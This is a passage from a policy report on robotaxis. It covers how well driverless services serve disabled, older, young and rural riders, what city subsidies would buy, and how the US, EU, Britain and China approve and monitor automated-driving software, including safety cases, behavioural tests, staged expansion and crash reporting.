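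Referring riders to another service helps only if that service is reliable. In NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?*, Washington resident Kelly Mack says most of the accessible Uber and Lyft rides she orders are canceled. The City of San Diego's *Equitable and Accessible Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026), an advisory letter, offers a more useful standard. It says at least 10% of each fleet should be wheelchair-accessible at all hours, with the same waiting times as other cars and help with boarding. For Waymo's Las Vegas permit, that would mean 100 accessible vehicles.

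### Age and smartphones

Older people who have stopped driving could benefit as much as blind people, but there is less evidence about them. The head of a San Diego seniors' foundation praises the service in *From the road* (2026), a Waymo announcement that gives no count of older riders. Waymo's new van, the Ojai, has a lower step and sliding doors, which should help people who are unsteady on their feet, but many of them could not manage a quarter-mile walk from the drop-off.

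Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) write that "anyone with a smartphone" can hail a ride in the cities Waymo serves. That group is large but excludes people who don't own a smartphone or can't use the app, many of whom are old or poor. They may need someone else to book for them.

Teenagers gain little mobility in California, where Waymo requires account holders to be at least 18 and has procedures to stop minors from riding alone. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services in the state, records these rules in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

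### Where the cars go

Waymo's service area passed 1,400 square miles in May 2026, with about 3,000 cars, according to Electrek. Waymo has since opened in more places but remains an urban service. Ruben Brunt, one of the blind riders in The Star, lives in Solano County and sometimes travels an hour across San Francisco Bay just to ride in a Waymo. The service gives him independence once he arrives but doesn't help him travel near his home.

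Simple geometry explains why rural service is hard. If free cars are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance from a passenger to the nearest one is

distance = 1 ÷ (2 × √(cars per square mile)).

Waymo's fleet averages about 2.1 cars per square mile, so if all of them were free, the nearest would be about a third of a mile away. With ten cars in a rural county of 1,000 square miles, the nearest would be 5 miles away on average. To match the city distance, the county would need more than 2,000 cars, for far fewer passengers. Automation removes the driver's wages but not the cost of the cars or of the miles they drive empty.

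Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a tally of company filings, lists 3.9 million Waymo trip requests in California in the last quarter of 2025. The company fulfilled 95.5% of them, leaving about 175,000 unmet. The trips touched 1,796 census tracts, roughly a fifth of the state's total. The fulfilment rate is a poor measure of the mobility gap, though, because people who live outside the service area, or who give up when they see the fare, may never make a request.

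Robotaxi use is uneven within San Francisco. Loa's *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco* combined trip records from September 2023 to August 2024 with census and land-use data. More trips started and ended in walkable areas with many jobs and a mix of land uses. Demand was lower in census tracts that public agencies classify as disadvantaged or as priorities for equity. Similar factors shaped demand for ride-hailing with human drivers, so robotaxi use seems to follow an existing pattern.

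Two features of the data limit what this result can show about poorer residents. Waymo didn't lift its San Francisco waitlist until mid-2024, according to Abdelhalim, so for most of the period the records cover only people admitted from the list. The records also show the tract where a trip starts or ends, which may not be where the rider lives, so a hospital cleaner going home would look the same as a tourist visiting a restaurant in the same tract.

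Public ridership totals don't show who gains mobility. Waymo's California cars carried 19.3 million passengers through December 2025, but that figure counts repeat riders once per trip and doesn't include riders' ages, incomes or disabilities. Abdelhalim describes the public reports as highly redacted. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* lists better measures for companies in its pilot programmes. Each company must report how many wheelchair-accessible rides people requested, how many it fulfilled and how many failed because no vehicle was available.

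### What a city could buy instead

Cities already pay for travel by people who can't drive. Paratransit is the door-to-door service that US transit agencies must provide for disabled people who can't use ordinary buses and trains. Its drivers help passengers board, but riders usually have to book ahead. Subsidised taxis are another option, and they can carry wheelchairs if a city requires it.

Fares give a first idea of what a subsidy would buy. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) relays average San Francisco prices from Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing services. The last two columns suppose that the rider pays $3, about the price of a bus ticket, and the city pays the rest:

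| Service | Average fare | City pays per ride | Rides per $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla, with a safety monitor | $8.17 | $5.17 | 193,000 |
| Lyft | $15.47 | $12.47 | 80,000 |
| Uber | $17.47 | $14.47 | 69,000 |
| Waymo | $19.69 | $16.69 | 60,000 |

At these prices, a city that wanted the most rides for its money would choose Lyft over Waymo. A blind person with a guide dog might reasonably prefer fewer rides that always turn up. Tesla is much cheaper, but its passengers wait longer, probably because the fleet is small. Its introductory price may not last, and Waymo's fares had fallen since June 2025, so the ranking could change.

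Without a subsidy, two return trips a week by Waymo would cost about $340 a month. Sarah Funes, who is partially blind and partially paralysed, told the New York Times she would use Waymo exclusively "if they didn't cost almost three times as much". The average premium in that article is only about 30%, but individual riders can face a much larger price difference.

Paratransit generally costs an agency far more per trip than a taxi fare, since it needs accessible vehicles and drivers who help passengers. If a paratransit trip costs $60 after the fare, replacing it with a Waymo trip subsidised at $16.69 would save about $43. But if the new service was so convenient that people took more than 3.6 times as many trips, the city would spend more in total, although the extra trips would be the main benefit to riders. The agency would also have to keep paratransit running for wheelchair users,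 and its cost per trip would probably rise as other passengers left.

Some transit agencies worry that automated cars could reduce mobility. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion partly because stalled cars could block its buses, trolleys and paratransit. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved the expansion in August 2026, ruling that the objections were outside the scope of their review. They had also received 29 letters of support, including several from organisations of blind people.

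Streetsblog SF's *AVs Can Do More Than Just Serve People* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that agencies are cutting early-morning services, thinly used routes and links to transit hubs because they cost too much to run. If a city paid for them, driverless vehicles could fill these gaps for people who can't afford a taxi.

California has another way to raise money for wheelchair access. Ride-hailing companies pay into a fund called Access for All and can subtract what they spend on accessible service from their payments. Uber requested such a reduction in its *Advice Letter No. 42A Supplement* (2026). The CPUC licenses robotaxis under a different category from Uber and Lyft. Unless the state also requires robotaxi companies to contribute, the fund could shrink as passengers switch to Waymo, leaving less money for accessible rides.

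### Has anyone's total travel changed?

Much of the research on future riders records what people expect to do. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) surveyed people in Wuhan, where robotaxis already operate, about the choices they would make, and received 211 responses to the online part. The National Center for Sustainable Transportation's *Scaling Shared Autonomous Vehicle Services* describes a planned study of expected use for commuting, shopping and healthcare, including in rural areas. Such surveys can reveal what puts people off, but people who say they would take a robotaxi to the clinic may not do so once they see the fare.

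Models estimate what people could reach. A policy brief from UC ITS, the University of California's transport research institute, examines how the benefits of shared automated services for access to jobs would differ by income and age. It uses a measure called the logsum. Each combination of job and way of commuting gets a score, V, which rises with its attractions and falls with its time and cost. If a dollar of cost lowers the score by β, then

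benefit in dollars = (ln Σe^V with the new service − ln Σe^V without it) ÷ β.

If the bus scores 0, a robotaxi scores −1 and β, the weight on each dollar, is 0.1, adding the robotaxi is worth $3.13 per trip to a worker with one job and one bus route. The robotaxi has value because it will suit the worker more on some days, even though the bus is usually the better choice. If the fare is $20 higher, the robotaxi's score drops to −3 and the benefit to 49 cents. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the assumed fare, and low-income workers, for whom a dollar matters more, lose it first as the fare rises.

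Actual rides are stronger evidence. But the extra rides that Shen, Liang and colleagues found on an Asian platform may have replaced trips by other means, so they don't show that customers went out more. *Not All Ride-Hailing Trips Are Created Equal* (Loa, Iogansen and colleagues, 2025) studied trips that people made only because ride-hailing existed. Such trips do count as added mobility, but the drivers were human.

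None of these studies followed people's travel by every means before and after robotaxis arrived, or counted jobs kept and medical appointments attended. A city could do this by offering ride credits to a random half of the disabled and older people who apply for them, and recording every trip both halves make. If people average 20 trips a week with a standard deviation of 12, detecting an increase of two trips would take about 560 people in each half:

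2 × 2.8² × (12 ÷ 2)² ≈ 564.

The experiment would have to include wheelchair users and offer them a vehicle they can board. Otherwise, it would measure the mobility gain only for people who can already use the current cars.

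## How deployment should be approved and monitored

Waymo did not need federal permission to release the software that mishandled school buses, or to release the fix. Supporters of this arrangement want companies to certify their own vehicles and recall them when a fault appears. Critics want a regulator to approve driving software before the public rides in vehicles that use it. A compromise is to let a company start small and expand only as its safety data justify it.

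The United States relies mainly on self-certification and recalls, while the European Union, Britain and China rely more on prior approval. All four also limit the size or operating area of some fleets, but they seldom tie those limits to safety results.

### Self-certification and recalls

US manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags but not how well software drives. According to NHTSA, manufacturers can add new technology without approval as long as it doesn't interfere with those standards or create an unreasonable risk.

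A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect has five working days to notify NHTSA, and must fix the defect free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative and order a recall if the company refuses to carry one out. The agency can act on a driving fault that no specific standard mentions, because the ban on unreasonable risk is general. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, calls this framework "elegant and effective", according to Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*.

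Waymo's recalls support his view, since they dealt with behaviour that no standard covered. But a recall starts only after something has gone wrong and NHTSA has found out about it.

The agency's main source of information is the Standing General Order, which it relaxed in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one. If a driverless car has a minor crash and nobody is hurt, the company has to report it only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Companies also no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a car needed a tow.

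The law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes the changes as modest. That is fair for injury research, because researchers already exclude most minor collisions. But the new threshold makes total crash counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare. NHTSA still acts on the reports. In May 2026, it opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi developer operating in Texas, after crash reports and footage raised doubts about how its cars changed lanes and responded to obstacles.

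The order is less secure than a law because a future administration could weaken or end the reports without a vote in Congress. NHTSA had to ask for approval to keep collecting them, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026).

### Brake pedals and exemptions

Most federal standards assume that a person is driving. On June 26, 2026, NHTSA proposed to stop requiring hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive. The vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances. The agency left the question of whether the software brakes at the right moment for a later rule.

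Proposals from earlier in the year would exempt driverless vehicles from rules on gear displays, windscreen wipers and defrosters. In October, NHTSA proposed allowing blue-green lights that identify a vehicle as driverless (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*). These changes are sensible, since a car with no driver does not need equipment such as a brake pedal. But they remove obstacles to deployment without adding any test of how well the vehicles drive.

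Until the standards change, a company whose vehicle lacks manual controls needs an exemption. NHTSA generally has to find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that meets the standards. Zoox applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards. Disability groups and Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported the application, and labour unions criticised it. The lawyer Fischer (2026) reports in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that in July 2026 NHTSA let Zoox commercially deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years.

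Zoox had to make a safety case to the government because its vehicle has no steering wheel. Waymo could put a much larger driverless fleet on the road without applying for an exemption because its cars have steering wheels, even though there is no driver to use them.

### A federal test of driving, still at an early stage

NHTSA plans to regulate how automated systems drive. Its project (RIN 2127-AM99) would identify "behavioral competencies" that a system must have and create objective, practicable and repeatable tests for them. The agency would also choose measures to track how each competency affects safety on the road. The federal rulemaking agenda lists the project at the "prerule" stage, with a first request for public comment planned for October 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have published the request yet.

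Morrison wants the requirements finished before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). That schedule is ambitious because NHTSA's three-year, $5 million partnership with an affiliate of SAE International to help develop the standard will end about six months after the deadline if it runs its full term.

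The U.S. Department of Transportation's *America Leads* (2026), a nonbinding national strategy released on September 3, includes the planned standard among its priorities through 2030. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, expects the strategy to lead to new voluntary guidance on over-the-air software updates, remote operations and emergency crews. Companies could ignore the guidance on updates, so the strategy leaves them as free to change their software as before.

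### States and Congress

States license and register vehicles and enforce traffic law, and the strategy does not change this. California requires permits from both its Department of Motor Vehicles and the CPUC, and the department can restrict part of a permit, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Texas used to require much less, but *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (ABC13 Houston, June 2026) reports that a new law requires driverless commercial operators to get state authorisation. *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) reports that a bill to allow deployment in Washington, D.C., failed in committee in November amid concerns about jobs and public safety.

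Developers dislike this patchwork of state rules, especially those whose trucks cross state lines. In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws. He also asked it to lift limits on deployment and to require companies to have safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling risks. Depending on how Congress wrote the law, joining the pilot might have protected Waymo from California's freeway ban, the quickest and most precise restriction any US regulator has so far put on Waymo's driving.

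Congress has not enacted a national framework. The SELF DRIVE Act would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated driving and would let developers remove manual controls. A highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would set federal safety requirements for driverless trucks and override some state rules. A House committee approved that bill in May, but the full House had not voted by mid-July, according to *Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026). *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) describes campaigners still fighting it in mid-November.

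The most specific proposal, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act from Representative Kevin Mullin of California, would require companies to answer a 24-hour emergency hotline within 30 seconds. During San Francisco's power cut, one 911 operator waited 53 minutes on Waymo's line. Under the act, officials could also order driverless cars out of an area for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply. Rules like these are easy to check and don't require agreement on how safe the software is overall.

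### Approval first in Europe, Britain and China

In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before a company can sell it, and other member states generally accept that approval. A 2022 regulation extended this to fully automated vehicles. The authority examines the company's safety management and evidence, and has the vehicle tested on tracks and roads. The regulation originally covered only small series, which for cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. Member states still decide where driverless services may run.

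UN Regulation No. 156 governs vehicle software updates in the EU, Britain, Japan and other countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates and must renew the certification at least every three years. It must also record which software version each vehicle runs and check whether an update affects any approved function. If an update does, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval before releasing it.

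On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum also approved a global technical regulation for automated driving, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and Britain. It is meant to harmonise performance requirements and how they are assessed. The vote doesn't change US law. Covington notes that NHTSA would first have to go through its own rulemaking, which is slow and uncertain.

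Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is clearer than US law about who is responsible. Ministers may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The principles for judging this must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is close to the standard Koopman proposes. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or developer, that is responsible for how it drives. Withholding safety information can be a crime. But most of the Act depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

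China is the strictest of these on updates. Since 2021 its industry ministry has required carmakers to get approval before adding or updating automated driving functions through software. In December 2025 the ministry approved its first two Level 3 models, for limited roads and speeds. Robotaxi services such as Apollo Go need permits from individual cities.

| Place | Before launch | Before a software update | Who can stop the cars |
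| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States (federal) | Company certifies its own vehicle | No approval | NHTSA, through a recall |
| California | State permits | Approval if the operating domain grows | The two agencies that issue permits |
| EU | Type approval | Approval if the update affects an approved function | National approval authority |
| Britain, once the Act is fully in effect | Type approval and authorisation | As in the EU, plus any conditions of authorisation | Ministers |
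| China | National or city permits | Approval for automated driving functions | The industry ministry or the city |

### One update under two systems

The software release that caused Waymo's school-bus fault changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. In the United States, Waymo chose the tests and approved the release itself, and it did not have to tell NHTSA beforehand. Every car had the fix 23 days before Waymo filed the recall on December 10, 2025. The recall mainly created a public record and gave NHTSA a promise it could later check.

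To send the same release to an approved fleet in the EU, Waymo would first have had to assess whether the change affected the approved driving system. A new way of predicting what other road users will do would almost certainly have affected it. Waymo would then have notified the approval authority, which would have decided what to re-examine and which tests to repeat. The authority could have refused the update, or withdrawn the vehicle's approval if a serious fault appeared later.

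Under the second system, an outsider could catch the fault, but only if the repeated tests include a stopped school bus and reproduce the conditions in which the fault occurs. Waymo's own tests missed it, even though Waymo knows its software much better than any authority would.

Prior approval can also delay the repair. The faulty release was in service for about eight weeks. Suppose a regulator takes w weeks to review each update and has a probability p of catching a fault like this one. If the review misses it, the fix has to wait another w weeks for approval, so the expected time with the fault on the road is

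(1 − p) × (8 + w) weeks.

Reviewing software updates before release can keep faults off the road, but it also delays the fix for any fault the review misses. Suppose a faulty update would normally be in use for eight weeks before it is fixed, and review adds w weeks to that time. If review catches a share p of such faults before release, the average exposure is (1 − p) × (8 + w) weeks, which is less than eight only if p is greater than w ÷ (8 + w). A two-week review therefore reduces exposure if it catches more than 20% of faults, while an eight-week review has to catch more than half. At two million miles a week, an eight-week delay would mean another 16 million miles driven with a fault that the review missed.

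Regulators can avoid most of this problem by treating updates differently according to what they do. A company should be free to restrict its cars immediately, for example by keeping them away from schools at pick-up time, because a restriction rarely creates a new danger. It could also send out an urgent fix immediately and notify the regulator the same day. Slower review makes more sense for updates that let cars drive on a new kind of road or replace a large part of the driving model, when the old version is safe enough to use in the meantime.

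### Safety cases

A regulator who reviews an update needs something to review. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, such as "the car is safe around school buses", and breaks that claim into smaller ones that engineers can support:

- The car recognises the bus and its flashing lights.
- It stops and stays stopped until the lights go off.
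- Remote staff can't wrongly tell it to proceed.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Perception tests might support the first and simulations the second, while the third depends on staff training and on whether the software can reject bad advice. When an update changes the prediction model, the company has to produce new evidence for the second claim. A safety case therefore suits software that keeps changing, because it shows which old tests are still valid.

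UL 4600, a standard that Koopman helped write, sets out how to assess whether a safety case for an autonomous product is complete. Companies that follow it are also expected to monitor the assumptions in the safety case after launch. If a company assumed that its cars would pass a stopped school bus less than once in a million encounters, a few violations in one month would show that the safety case had failed, even if there had been no crashes.

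The main weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it and can leave out whatever it hasn't thought of. A case without the claim about remote staff would have looked complete until the remote agent's mistake in Austin in January 2026. A long document can also give a false impression of rigour. Waymo has published its method, but outsiders can't check the evidence behind each release. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, note that the details of companies' testing are largely inaccessible. A safety case would be much more convincing if an independent assessor had access to that evidence and reviewed it.

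AV STEP, a proposed US programme in which companies could volunteer for more oversight, might have provided some of this. NHTSA proposed it in the last days of the Biden administration and withdrew it in June 2026. Industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety advocates thought a voluntary scheme was too weak. Both objections reflect the same flaw, that the companies most in need of oversight would be the least likely to volunteer.

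### A driving test for software

Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Michigan, propose a two-part test that an outside body could run without seeing the code.

The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driving test and covers 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic and responding to a vehicle that cuts in. For the cut-in, the researchers took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and calculated how hard a driver would have to brake to avoid a crash. They created cases at several levels of difficulty, with extra cases at the hardest level, which requires harder braking than about 99% of human drivers used. They run every case three times, and the system fails the skill if it collides even once.

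The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate by putting the software in simulated traffic. Dangerous events are so rare in normal traffic that this would take an enormous amount of simulated driving, so the researchers make other vehicles behave dangerously more often and then correct for it. The method is called importance sampling. Each crash counts as

weight = probability in real traffic ÷ probability in the test.

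Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one trip in 100,000, and the test raises that to one in 10. Each resulting crash then has a weight of 1/10,000. If 1,000 simulated trips include 100 such cut-ins and the car crashes in 50 of them, the estimated crash rate is 50 × (1/10,000) ÷ 1,000, or one in 200,000 trips. This matches the true rate for a car that crashes in half of all dangerous cut-ins, and the test needs only 1,000 trips instead of millions to estimate it.

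In Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, the researchers apply both parts to Autoware.Universe, a widely used open-source Level 4 system. It passed six of the 14 skills. These are some of the results:

| Situation | Test cases | Ended in a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person crossing away from a marked crossing | 33 | 79% |
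| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another vehicle turning left | 99 | 56% |
| Autoware turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Autoware turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% |
| Person at a marked crossing | 50 | 0% |
| Vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% |

In simulated traffic, Autoware crashed about once every 332 miles. The researchers put the human rate at one crash per 333,000 miles, about 1,000 times lower. That ratio is probably too high because the human figure leaves out unreported crashes. But even if people had twice as many crashes as the records show, Autoware's crash rate would still be about 500 times the human rate.

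The result shows that a system labelled "Level 4" is not necessarily safe, and that an outside test can identify a system that isn't ready. It is not evidence about Waymo, whose software is far more advanced. The researchers also found a fault that made Autoware stop unexpectedly at some roundabouts, which its developers then fixed.

The test would need improving before it could become a legal requirement. Its 14 skills cover crash types that account for 63% of reported crashes in one Michigan county. They don't include school buses, floodwater, closed lanes or police hand signals, which led to Waymo's recalls. A car also passes as long as it never collides, so it could pass even if it blocked an ambulance. Autoware passed the skills for handling cut-ins and people crossing, even though it overreacted to most of the cut-ins and waited several seconds after people had finished crossing.

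A system with no failures in 50 randomly chosen cases could still have a true failure rate of nearly 6%. If the cases are fixed and public, a company can also train its model on them until it passes, without making it much safer in other cases. Drawing new cases from the same range for each test would help, but Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, and a fixed list makes that easier.

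The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* describes a lack of consensus on the criteria for evaluating automated driving systems. A behavioural test is therefore best used as a minimum requirement. It can keep a system like Autoware off public roads, but it can't show that a better system is good enough to run 20,000 cars.

### Expanding in stages

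The argument for starting small is that no test before launch can replace experience on the road. Suppose a regulator lets a new company run 100 driverless cars, each driving 1,300 miles a week, about as far as Waymo's do. In 15 weeks they would cover about two million miles. Human drivers would have about 7.5 injury crashes over that distance, according to Waymo's benchmark. The regulator could allow expansion if the fleet had no more than two.

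A fleet only as safe as human drivers would pass this test about 2% of the time, compared with about 85% for one as safe as Waymo's. If the safer fleet failed, the company could keep driving it and try again. A company could therefore show within months that its injury rate was below the human benchmark, while exposing the public to only a small fleet.

Current limits don't work like this. Zoox's exemption allows 2,500 vehicles a year. If that many vehicles each drove as far as a Waymo car, they would cover two million miles in less than a week, so the cap allows a far larger fleet than a first measurement requires. The EU's original limit of 1,500 was also fixed, and it applied equally to companies with good and bad records.

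Approval shouldn't depend only on a low rate of injury crashes. Waymo's fleet would have easily met that condition during the weeks when it was illegally passing stopped school buses. A regulator would also need to set limits on serious traffic violations and interference with emergency crews, and to approve major changes in operating domain separately, so that a good record on city streets doesn't automatically allow a fleet onto freeways.

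Requiring Waymo to go back to 100 cars after each major update would be unreasonable, since its long record and its tests both provide some evidence that the new software is safe. A fairer rule would be to send a major update to part of the fleet first and expand it after a few weeks without new kinds of failure. Waymo already introduces releases gradually, so the main change would be that someone outside the company could stop the rollout.

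### Too few people to check

All these options need staff, but NHTSA's workforce has been shrinking. It fell by 30%, from a peak of 790 employees in 2024 to 554 by January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). The administration requested a 6.8% budget cut for 2026, and Congress provided $23 million less than requested.

The agency was slow even before the cuts. Between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered it to issue 22 rules, and by 2022 it had finished six, all late. This record is the best reason to doubt it will complete its first driving-performance standard by January 2029.

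Reviewing every update would add a lot of work. If ten developers each sent out six major releases a year, and each release took five people eight weeks to review, NHTSA would need about 50 reviewers, equal to 9% of its current workforce. The reviewers would also need skills that driverless-car companies pay very well for.

European authorities rely on specialist testing organisations for some of this work, and manufacturers pay them. That makes approval affordable for governments, but it gives the testers a reason to please the manufacturers. The US could adopt a similar system but charge companies a fee and let the regulator choose the tester.

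Self-certification needs fewer staff at the start, but NHTSA has to investigate faults after they appear. In 2026 it was examining Waymo, Tesla and Avride at the same time. Rules that a regulator can check automatically become more valuable when it is short of staff, and reporting rules are the easiest of these to write.

### What mileage and version reports would reveal

Requiring every company to report its driverless miles by city, month and software version would fill the largest gap in the evidence. IIHS could then calculate crash rates for Zoox and Tesla's robotaxis, as it did for Waymo. The proposed AV Safety Data Act would require companies to report mileage. Companies already record mileage and software versions, so reporting them would cost little.

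Version numbers would help most just after an update. At Waymo's spring 2026 mileage, its long-run rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles implies about five such crashes every two weeks. If a new release tripled the rate, there would be about 16. A regulator could investigate whenever there were 12 or more in two weeks, which would happen by chance in less than 1% of two-week periods with unchanged software and in about 85% with the worse release.

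This check takes much less driving than comparing two new releases, because the fleet's long record provides a reliable baseline. If only a tenth of the cars had the new release, though, it would take about 20 weeks, and it would be impossible without knowing which cars had the release. Reports would also have to arrive quickly. NHTSA now receives reports of less serious crashes monthly, so it might learn of the change a few weeks late.

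Companies can argue that detailed version data would reveal trade secrets. A sensible compromise would be for them to publish the mileage for each version, identified only by a number, and describe the changes only to the regulator. Small improvements from one release to the next would still be hard to detect.

Catching the next fault like the school-bus one would require companies to report traffic violations and blocked emergency vehicles as well as crashes. California began requiring some of this in July 2026. Its police can now issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles.
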